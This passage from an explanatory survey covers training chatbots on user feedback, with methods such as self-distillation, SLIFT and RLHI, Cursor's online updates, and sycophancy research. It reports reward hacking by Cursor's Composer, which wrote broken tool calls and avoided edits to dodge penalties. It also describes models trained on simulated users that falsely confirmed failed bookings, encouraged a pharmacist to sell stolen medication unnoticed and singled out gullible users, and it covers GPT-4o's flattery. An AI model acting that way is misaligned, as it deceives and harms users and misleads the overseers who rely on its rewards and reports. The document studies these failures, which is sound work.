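If goodbyes still attracted hearts at twice the average rate, the additional goodbyes would account for only about two percentage points of the 28% increase in hearts. Most of the rest may have come from the model's more cheerful tone, including its greater use of exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

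Each of the three rewards had its own set of prompts, so on the P[Love] prompts only the KL penalty seems to have counted against a needless, unhelpful goodbye. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness model also scores the response highly. A goodbye could still be rewarded when the user really is leaving. They haven't tested this, and it would work only if the helpfulness model could recognise an unnecessary goodbye.

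### Learning directly from follow-up messages

A heart only tells the developer that a user reacted well, whereas a follow-up message can explain what was wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the fact that language models can often correct themselves after reading a complaint. Their method, *self-distillation*, trains the model to behave from the start as it would have behaved after the complaint:

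1. The model answers a conversation x with a response y, and the user replies with a message o.
2. The researchers add o to the original prompt, label it as a future message, and tell the model to use it as a guide.
3. With this longer prompt, the same model calculates how probable each token of its original response would have been. These probabilities come from the *hindsight policy*, π(y|x, o).
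4. Training makes each token more probable if the hindsight policy favours it and less probable if it doesn't.

The score for the i-th token, given the tokens before it, is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)].

In one example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.90 and the comma after it a probability of 0.60. With the complaint in the prompt, these might become 0.95 and 0.03. The score is log(0.95/0.90) = 0.05 for "YES" and log(0.03/0.60) = −3.0 for the comma. Training therefore keeps the answer and discourages the model from continuing after it.

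The update comes from reducing the KL divergence between the original policy and the hindsight policy at each token, with the hindsight policy held fixed. If v stands for a possible next token, the gradient of that divergence is

Σ ∇π(v) · log [π(v)/π_hindsight(v)] + Σ ∇π(v).

The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since ∇π(v) = π(v) · ∇log π(v), the first sum is the average of −A(v) · ∇log π(v) over the tokens that the policy would write. Moving downhill therefore changes the model's parameters in the direction

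Σ Aᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎), summed over the tokens of the response.

The developer doesn't need sentiment labels, preference pairs or rewritten answers. Unrelated follow-up messages have little effect. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27*4?", all the scores were close to zero. But users who leave without replying contribute nothing, so the researchers had to drop about 6,000 of the 20,000 WildFeedback conversations.

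They trained several models on the other 14,000 conversations, which contained about 50,000 follow-up messages. The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3, an open model. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use an LLM judge to compare responses with those of a reference model, IFEval checks whether responses follow precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions.

| | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-8B, uncurated data |
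|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The last column shows a run on 14,000 WildChat conversations picked at random instead of selected for feedback. The gains were smaller, and maths and coding got slightly worse. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the recorded ChatGPT responses to test whether imitation explained the gains. This cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so imitation did not explain them.

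Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), who have a competing method, later got the opposite result. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, they applied self-distillation to Qwen3-8B with 15,000 other pieces of feedback from WildChat. IFEval fell from 82.6 to 79.8, AlpacaEval from 44.5 to 41.8 and MMLU-Pro from 62.3 to 60.5. They trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and scored IFEval more strictly, so the two trials aren't directly comparable. Still, the original gains may not carry over to another set of conversations.

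### Adapting to one simulated user

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether the method could adapt a model to one person. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners, and Qwen3-4B learned from the replies. A judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% of the time after 200. Adapting the model worked as well as putting the user's preferences in the prompt, and sometimes better.

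When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to them. In another test, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones.

Real users will probably be harder to learn from. The simulated user had instructions to comment only on the preferences being tested, and the judge had instructions to ignore factual errors. Li and colleagues used a language model to assess the feedback in two training sets. It rated 97.0% of the simulated feedback as fully usable, meaning relevant, specific and possible to act on, but only 50.4% of the feedback from real users.

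### Does self-distillation maximise the user's reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, under idealised assumptions, their method implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward. They apply Boltzmann rationality to the follow-up message:

p(o|x, y) = p(o|x) · exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y).

Here p(o|x) is the probability of the message before anyone knows the response, and r(x, y, o) is the reward when message o follows response y. Z(x, y) is the sum of p(o|x) · exp(r(x, y, o)) over all possible messages, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also assume that the hindsight policy follows Bayes' rule, so that π(y|x, o) is proportional to π(y|x) · p(o|x, y). The score of a whole response is then

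log [π(y|x, o) / π(y|x)] = log [p(o|x, y) / p(o|x)] = r(x, y, o) − log Z(x, y).

The average of this over the messages that the user might send is r(x, y) − log Z(x, y). The first term is the user's average reward, which seems to support the claim. In DPO, a similar term cancels when a developer compares two responses, because it depends only on the prompt. Here Z also depends on the response, so log Z doesn't cancel.

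A calculation in this stylised model shows how much that matters. Suppose two replies are possible, each with probability 0.5 before anyone knows the response. Response A is worth 5 whichever reply follows. Response B is worth 0 after the first reply and −4 after the second.

| | Average reward | log Z | Expected training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Response B | −0.07 | −0.68 | 0.60 |

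The signal favours B, though the user would much prefer A. For B, Z = 0.5 · (exp(0) + exp(−4)) = 0.51, and the first reply follows 98% of the time, so the average reward is −0.07.

B scores higher because it raises the chance of one of the user's two replies from 50% to 98%, while A leaves the chances even. In this model, the expected signal equals the KL divergence between p(o|x, y) and p(o|x). It can't be negative, and adding 100 to the reward of A under both replies wouldn't change it. The signal therefore measures how much the response affects the user's next message, not how good the response is.

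The Bayesian assumption also conflicts with the YES-or-NO example. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "YES" and "YES, water is wet", and users complain after 80% of the long answers and 1% of the short ones. By Bayes' rule, a complaint raises the probability that the answer was long from 50% to 99%. The long answer should then get a positive score, but the opposite happened in the example.

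The real method gets this example right because its prompt tells the model to use the complaint as a guide. This in effect treats the user's message as an instruction that should have applied from the start. That makes sense for "I said YES or NO only", but not for a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. The argument about hidden rewards therefore gives little reason to expect the method to work, so support for it has to come from the experiments.

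### Sorting feedback before the update

Li and colleagues' own method, SLIFT, deals with the vegan problem by splitting each message into separate points and comparing each one with the original request:

- A *Fix* is something that every fully valid answer must satisfy, such as telling the reader to boil the pasta.
- A *Spec* is compatible with the request, but a valid answer could leave it out. Making the recipe vegan is an example.
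- A *Null* gives no reliable guidance on the original request, as when the user asks for a poem next.

The language model sorts the points of feedback itself. Qwen3-8B labeled only 19.4% of the points in real feedback as Fixes, 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Nulls. Plain self-distillation would have trained on all three kinds in the same way. On samples of this feedback, an independent model agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels of each kind.

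SLIFT uses two *adapters*, small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged. The Generalist learns from Fixes by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. The Specialist reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then either keeps the answer or suggests a change. If it suggests a change, the Generalist revises the answer once. The researchers train the Specialist on Specs, but only when something in the request or the answer makes the change relevant.

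Training Qwen3-8B on feedback from real users raised its IFEval score from 82.6 to 86.4 and its AlpacaEval score from 44.5 to 47.7, but hardly changed its MMLU-Pro score. The Generalist alone, which learned only the Fixes, reached 84.4 on IFEval and 47.0 on AlpacaEval, so it accounted for most of the AlpacaEval gain. Training the Generalist on both Fixes and Specs raised its AlpacaEval score only to 44.6.

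The Specialist also needed examples of when to leave an answer unchanged. Without them, the IFEval score fell to 72.2, presumably because the Specialist kept revising answers that already followed the instructions.

SLIFT doesn't personalise the model, because the Specialist has no information about who is asking. If many users want shorter work emails, the Specialist can learn to suggest shortening them. But a vegan who asks for a pasta recipe without mentioning their diet will still get one with cheese.

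### Rewrites and rewards based on the user's history

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which learns from users' follow-up messages by creating preference pairs. In the paper's classification of WildChat, users tried again with some feedback in about 27% of their messages and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%.

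In one version of RLHI, the model rewrites its response using the user's feedback, and the rewrite becomes the preferred response in a DPO pair. A second version also covers requests that got no feedback. The model writes 64 responses, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a pair. In both versions, a language model first summarises the user's past conversations in a *persona*, which the researchers add to the prompt during training. The second version also gives the persona to the reward model.

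The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. An LLM judge compared each response with ChatGPT's original one, taking the user's history into account.

| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's original response |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% |
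| Reward model with personas | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. Rewriting without the feedback gained 13.8 percentage points, and the feedback added another 5.7. Personas added only 3.4 points to what the reward model achieved without them. On AlpacaEval, where there is no user history, feedback and personas each made a difference of less than one point.

Ten people also compared responses in the same way and preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. They hadn't written the conversations, so they had to guess what the users would have liked.

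Noisy feedback was again a problem. Training on unfiltered rewrites gained 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 after the researchers filtered them with reward models. One filter removed any rewrite that scored below the original response. This screens out harmful or confused requests, but also good rewrites that the reward model scores too low. The filter could easily discard feedback from users with unusual tastes.

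Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten people. A company that relies on its most active users for feedback may therefore get a worse model than the size of its dataset suggests.

### Where to store what the model learns

A developer can put what they learn from feedback into the model's weights or store it as notes that the model reads before answering. Li and colleagues compared the two on MemoryBench, which gives a system simulated feedback on some tasks and then tests it on others. Qwen3-8B averaged 49.2 with no feedback. It scored about 48.9 when it could look up similar past conversations, and 43.0 to 47.5 with four more elaborate memory systems. When the feedback was used to update the weights, it scored 49.6 with plain self-distillation and 55.9 with SLIFT.

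The test probably understates the value of notes, because the new tasks didn't come from returning users with known tastes. If someone is vegan, recording that in a note is simpler than retraining the model and easier to correct. Retraining is better suited to fixing a missing step in a recipe, because every user benefits from the fix. Notes also add computation to each answer, since the model has to find and read them first.

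In experiments with simulated users, Kleine Buening and colleagues changed the model's weights for one person at a time, which would be expensive with millions of users. Jin and colleagues instead trained one shared model to follow a persona, so the company stores only a short text for each user. In between, a business could use one adapter for hundreds of employees who follow the same conventions.

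### Feedback on an older model's responses

Recorded feedback is usually about responses from another model or an earlier version of the same one. The responses in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen on those conversations, they scored tokens that Qwen might never have written. Correcting exactly for this mismatch would require the GPT models' token probabilities, which the dataset doesn't include, so they accepted a biased update.

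Li and colleagues prove that, for their version of the method, this bias (the difference between the update from recorded responses and the update from the model's own responses) is at most 2 · G · D. G is the largest possible gradient at any single token. D measures how much the beginnings of the recorded responses differ from those the current model would write, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Two models seldom write the same first fifty words, so D is probably close to 1 for long responses. The limit is then close to 2G, which is so loose that even an update in the wrong direction could satisfy it.

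Jin and colleagues avoided training on ChatGPT's text by having Llama write replacement responses that fitted the surrounding conversation. This creates a different mismatch, because the users were complaining about ChatGPT's responses. For example, if a user asked for more detail, Llama's replacement may already have contained it.

The cleanest solution is to release the updated model and collect new reactions. Li and colleagues simulated this with two rounds of training, using feedback on the updated model for the second. SLIFT raised the score from 49.2 to 53.1 in the first round and 54.9 in the second, while plain self-distillation raised it to 50.1 and then 50.6. A company that collects feedback this way has to expose users to each new version before it knows how well that version works.

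### Cursor's updates every few hours

The code editor company Cursor updates its deployed model several times a day. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model on users' reactions to its suggestions.

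They wanted Tab to show fewer suggestions that users would reject. In their simplified example, Tab should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The reward is then 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

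A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15. When the chance is only 10%, the average reward is −0.15, so the model does better by staying silent. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

Cursor doesn't need a reward model here, because every suggestion soon gets a real reaction. The update uses the *policy gradient*:

∇(average reward) = the average of R(s, a) · ∇log π(a|s).

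Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion or the decision to show nothing, and R is the reward. Self-distillation has the same form, but scores each token separately instead of giving one reward to the whole action.

The formula is exact only if the current model produced the suggestions, so after each update Cursor has to release the new model and collect new user reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Tab improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

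That helps someone trying to concentrate, but acceptance can also be a misleading target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub also began to count how much of the accepted text users kept.

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs automatic tests for serious regressions and releases the new version if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a very large batch.

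In live comparisons, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error, so it is hard to say how much users would notice.

Composer also found two faults in the reward system:

- To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a *tool call* in the right format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures.
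- Part of the reward depended on the code that Composer edited. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

A reward model that scores each response separately can instead make a chatbot ask too few questions. In both cases, the reward doesn't account for what happens after the response. A question delays the programmer, so it is worth asking only if the answer improves the final code.

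Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such faults easier to spot, because real users object to behavior that can still score well on a benchmark. This is persuasive when users can see the fault, as they can when an assistant asks questions and never writes any code, but less so when errors take months to appear or the model has learned to influence users' reactions.

Frequent updates also depend on fast feedback. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of an edit. As Composer takes on longer tasks, they may return only every few hours, although their feedback should then be clearer because they can judge a finished result. If the best evidence is whether code still works a month later, a developer who updates the model every five hours can't wait for it. The developer could update on quick signals and use the slower ones to check whether those updates were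 good.

Cursor has also used a form of self-distillation that doesn't rely on users' follow-up messages. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, Cursor adds a short hint at the point where the model made a mistake. If the model called a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the hint might list the available tools. Cursor then trains the model to behave as it would have with the hint. Because Cursor writes the hints for specific mistakes, it doesn't have to work out which user messages should change the model for everyone.

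### Forgetting and gradual drift

Each update can damage abilities that the feedback doesn't cover. Kleine Buening and colleagues found almost no change in Qwen3-8B's scores on tests of common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. But when Li and colleagues tried the same method, the MMLU-Pro score fell by almost two points. The score stayed almost the same with SLIFT, which included a penalty for moving away from the original model.

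With frequent updates, the choice of reference policy for that penalty becomes important. If the developer uses the previous version each time, the penalty limits each step but not the total change. After n updates with the same reward, the policy is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(n · r(x, y)/λ),

which is what a single update with a penalty n times weaker would produce.

If the student's polite and blunt emails have rewards of 1 and 0 and the penalty is strong (λ = 10), one update raises the probability of the polite email only from 0.60 to 0.62. With an update every five hours, that probability reaches about 0.71 after a day, and after a month the model would write the blunt email less than once in a million times. These repeated updates would reinforce any error in the reward just as strongly.

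A developer can prevent this by measuring the divergence from a fixed, thoroughly tested version. The penalty then limits the total change, including useful changes, so the developer has to replace the fixed version from time to time. Each replacement is a good time to repeat the slower tests that don't fit into a five-hour cycle.

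## When the model learns to influence the feedback

A policy trained on user feedback can earn better feedback by giving better responses, or by changing what users see, believe or want so that they react well to responses that are no better. Suppose a travel chatbot books 60% of the flights people ask for. Users press thumbs-up whenever it confirms a booking and thumbs-down whenever it reports a failure. One update fixes half of the failures, raising the booking rate to 80%. Another update leaves the booking rate at 60% but makes the chatbot falsely confirm half of the failed bookings. Either way, 80% of requests get a thumbs-up, and the two feedback logs look identical.

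The usual model of the human can't represent the difference, because it assumes that a response affects the feedback only through its quality. A fuller model would be P(feedback | what the user saw, believed and wanted), and the chatbot's messages can affect all three. A developer who leaves out these effects will count every false confirmation as a good response, and the next update will make false confirmations more common.

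### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this effect in a controlled experiment. They built four settings:

- *Therapy*: a user wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal, and likes being encouraged.
- *Booking*: a user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool always fails. The user can't see the tool and dislikes hearing about errors.
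- *Advice*: a user is unsure whether to try something risky. If they do try it, the simulation gives them a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- *Politics*: a user's question reveals their opinion, and they like agreement.

The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 128,000 openings for these conversations. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of the conversations, and trained it over repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which rated its responses from 1 to 10. The researchers marked the top sixteenth of conversations as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad, as a stand-in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and then trained the model on these labels with KTO.

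Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely so that nobody would notice. In the booking setting, the model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or carried on as if it had never tried to book. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

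The experiment shows that a model's earlier safety training may fail quickly when users reward harmful responses. It doesn't show how often real users do this, because the researchers wrote the simulated users so that harmful responses would often get the best ratings.

### Targeting a small minority

Most people discussing addiction probably don't want encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues also mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The others were described as independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest appropriately.

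An invented example shows why a small minority of gameable users can be enough to reward a model for encouraging them instead of giving honest advice. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while other users rate them 2 and 8. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets higher average ratings by encouraging the gameable users, however few there are, whereas a model that can't benefits from encouraging everyone only if more than half of them are gameable. A smaller share of gameable users only gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

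The model could also identify gameable users when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In another test, half of the users were gameable, and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to use the colour to tell them apart. When the researchers made the openings identical, the model worked out which kind of user it had from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. A chatbot that remembers its users has far more information about them than a favourite colour.

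### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. One was to add standard safety examples to each round of training, but this made little difference even when those examples were 75% of the data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in a fourth version they used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. The filter missed this subtler behaviour even though its input included the failed tool calls and its instructions classed hiding an error as deceptive.

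In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that were left. Training only on examples that look acceptable therefore doesn't guarantee an acceptable model.

Ordinary safety benchmarks mostly missed the problem. Training on gameable users often left scores for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour in the therapy setting. To detect the problem, a developer would have to test the model on conversations like those in the training data, including the details that identify vulnerable users.

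The researchers also asked one trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. For one user who was trying to stay off methamphetamine, it also wrote that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back. This is weak evidence that the model planned to manipulate anyone, because the prompt pushed it hard to give motives and such reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer.

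Other work supports parts of the result. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead real human evaluators about factual and programming questions. Kongsilp's shopping models failed in a related way with simulated users, collapsing after training on polite thanks for failed purchases. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites later evidence that misaligned training examples and conversations with biased users can also make models dishonest. It also cites newer remedies, such as rewards designed specifically to reduce deception. None of this work measures how often a chatbot trained on ratings from its real users would learn to target some of them.

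### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs ratings to the training reward. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the first of two explanations it published, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

In its second explanation, published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update also aimed to make better use of memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

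Suppose an honest response scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of 20%, the honest response wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If thumbs have a weight of 50%, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.60, so a change in weights can favor flattery without anyone deciding to reward it. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and because several things changed at once, we can't tell from the episode how much the thumbs data contributed.

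The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran a live comparison with a small number of users that measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people like being flattered, all of these can improve when the model flatters them more. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it were positive.

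The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when live comparisons looked good. Volunteers would try some future versions first, and OpenAI would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. OpenAI did not commit in either explanation to keeping thumbs ratings out of training. Its promises mostly concern catching a bad model before release, and neither explanation gives evidence of how well these measures work.

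### Flattery that users rate highly

OpenAI's users may have liked the model because it helped them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's ratings of a flattering chatbot match its effect on their judgment.

The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. In one post, a person asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate, The Decoder reports.

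In three experiments, 2,405 people then received responses that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Some imagined being in one of the Reddit disputes, while others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the effect of the endorsing responses compared with the disapproving ones, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
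|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

A developer who saw only the last two rows would conclude that the flattering chatbot was better. Participants also trusted it more, and often described it as objective or honest. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. In a third experiment, telling people that the response came from an AI made them rate it lower but did not reduce its effect on their judgment.

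The experiments compared flattery with disapproval but included no neutral response, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more willing to apologise. It is also hard to say who was right in the real conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they looked for ambiguous ones, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. This is less of a problem for the imagined disputes, because the Reddit community had judged them, and the effects there were larger.

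### How training amplifies a taste for agreement

Training can amplify even a slight human preference for agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Under the usual KL penalty, training multiplies the odds that a model agrees with a user's mistake by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over the model's agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over its correcting responses.

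Suppose a model agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, training raises the rate to 29%. With λ = 0.25, it rises to 65%. If the model had started at only 1%, training with the weaker penalty would raise the rate to 7%. A stronger penalty therefore reduces the damage but doesn't reverse it, and the damage is greatest where the model was already unsure.

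To see how common such rewards are, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The researchers scored the responses with public reward models, and the agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

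A developer can stop training from increasing agreement by subtracting λ · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim (0.5 in the example above). Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. They cite a 2024 study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when used to choose among finished responses. The developer would also need a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims, because a model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

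Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate responses to their own prompts, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to favour responses that share it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, user feedback is especially prone to this bias, since users nearly always rate answers to their own questions.

The evidence from human preference data is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected responses were in three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts, the preferred response was more agreeable in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%. The rest were ties. Some of this small preference for agreement is deserved, because users are often right. But when users made moral claims that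 the researchers' grader judged invalid, the gap grew from 8.6 to 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, so those annotators slightly preferred less agreement.

This fits the suspicion about people rating their own conversations, though the datasets also differ in their participants, questions and instructions. It is also a reason not to penalize all agreement, since that would penalize a model for confirming true statements.

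### Rewarding what the user can see

Flattery works in plain sight, whereas the false booking works because the user can't see what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse RLHF when people see only part of what a model did. They assume that people are Boltzmann-rational about the value they expect, given what they saw:

value as judged = Σ P(outcome | what the user saw) · value of the outcome, summed over the possible outcomes.

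Suppose a successful booking is worth 1 to the user. A failure that the chatbot reports is worth 0, because the user can book elsewhere. A hidden failure is worth −2, because the user finds out at the airport. Users think a confirmation is 90% likely to be true, so they value it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. The chatbot can also prove a success by attaching a long technical log, but the effort of reading it subtracts 0.2 from the booking's value to the user.

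| What the chatbot does | True value | Value as judged |
|---|---|---|
| Books the flight and confirms it | 1 | 0.7 |
| Books the flight and attaches the log | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fails and reports the failure | 0 | 0 |
| Fails and claims success | −2 | 0.7 |

A policy trained on these judgments will claim success after every failure. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where a policy looks better than the best one because it makes people overestimate it more. The policy will also attach the log after every success, which they call *overjustification*, where a policy gives up real value so that people won't underestimate it. If 60% of bookings succeed, the trained policy appears to have an average value of 0.76, but its true average value is −0.32. The best policy appears to have an average value of 0.42, and its true average value is 0.60.

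Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. They assume that what happened fully determines what people see, and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons. Under these assumptions, if RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one, the suboptimal policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same holds for DPO. The gap disappears if users know exactly how the chatbot behaves and reason perfectly about it, since they would then know that a confirmation without a log is always false.

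One remedy is to model what the user could see. If a is the value of a real booking and b the value of a hidden failure, the developer can interpret the judgment of a plain confirmation as

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.7.

This alone isn't enough to determine a and b, because a = 0.5 and b = 2.5 also fit, and under those values the chatbot's best option would be to hide a failure. The log supplies the missing information. If users judge a booking with a log to be worth 0.8, and the developer knows that reading the log lowers the value by 0.2, then a = 1 and b = −2. But the answer depends heavily on how much users trust the chatbot. A developer who thought users believed 70% of confirmations would infer b = 0 and conclude that hidden failures are no worse than reported ones.

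Lang and colleagues tested this remedy in four versions of two toy tasks, in which an assistant installs software and can hide error messages or produce too much output. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four. Modelling the person's beliefs led to the right action in three, though the researchers attributed one of these to luck because the feedback didn't determine which action was right. They also knew exactly what the simulated person believed, whereas developers don't know this about their users. It may be more practical to show some raters everything the chatbot did, including its tool calls, and combine their judgments with the cheaper feedback from users.

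Another remedy is to ask for feedback after the consequences are known. The traveller who was turned away at the airport would then rate the false confirmation badly. Researchers have begun to try delayed ratings on language models. But a delay helps only if the user learns of the consequences. For example, someone who never apologised to a friend may not find out that an apology would have saved the friendship.

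### When the model changes what people want

A later judgment is also less useful if the chatbot has changed the person who makes it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If an assistant shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more of them.

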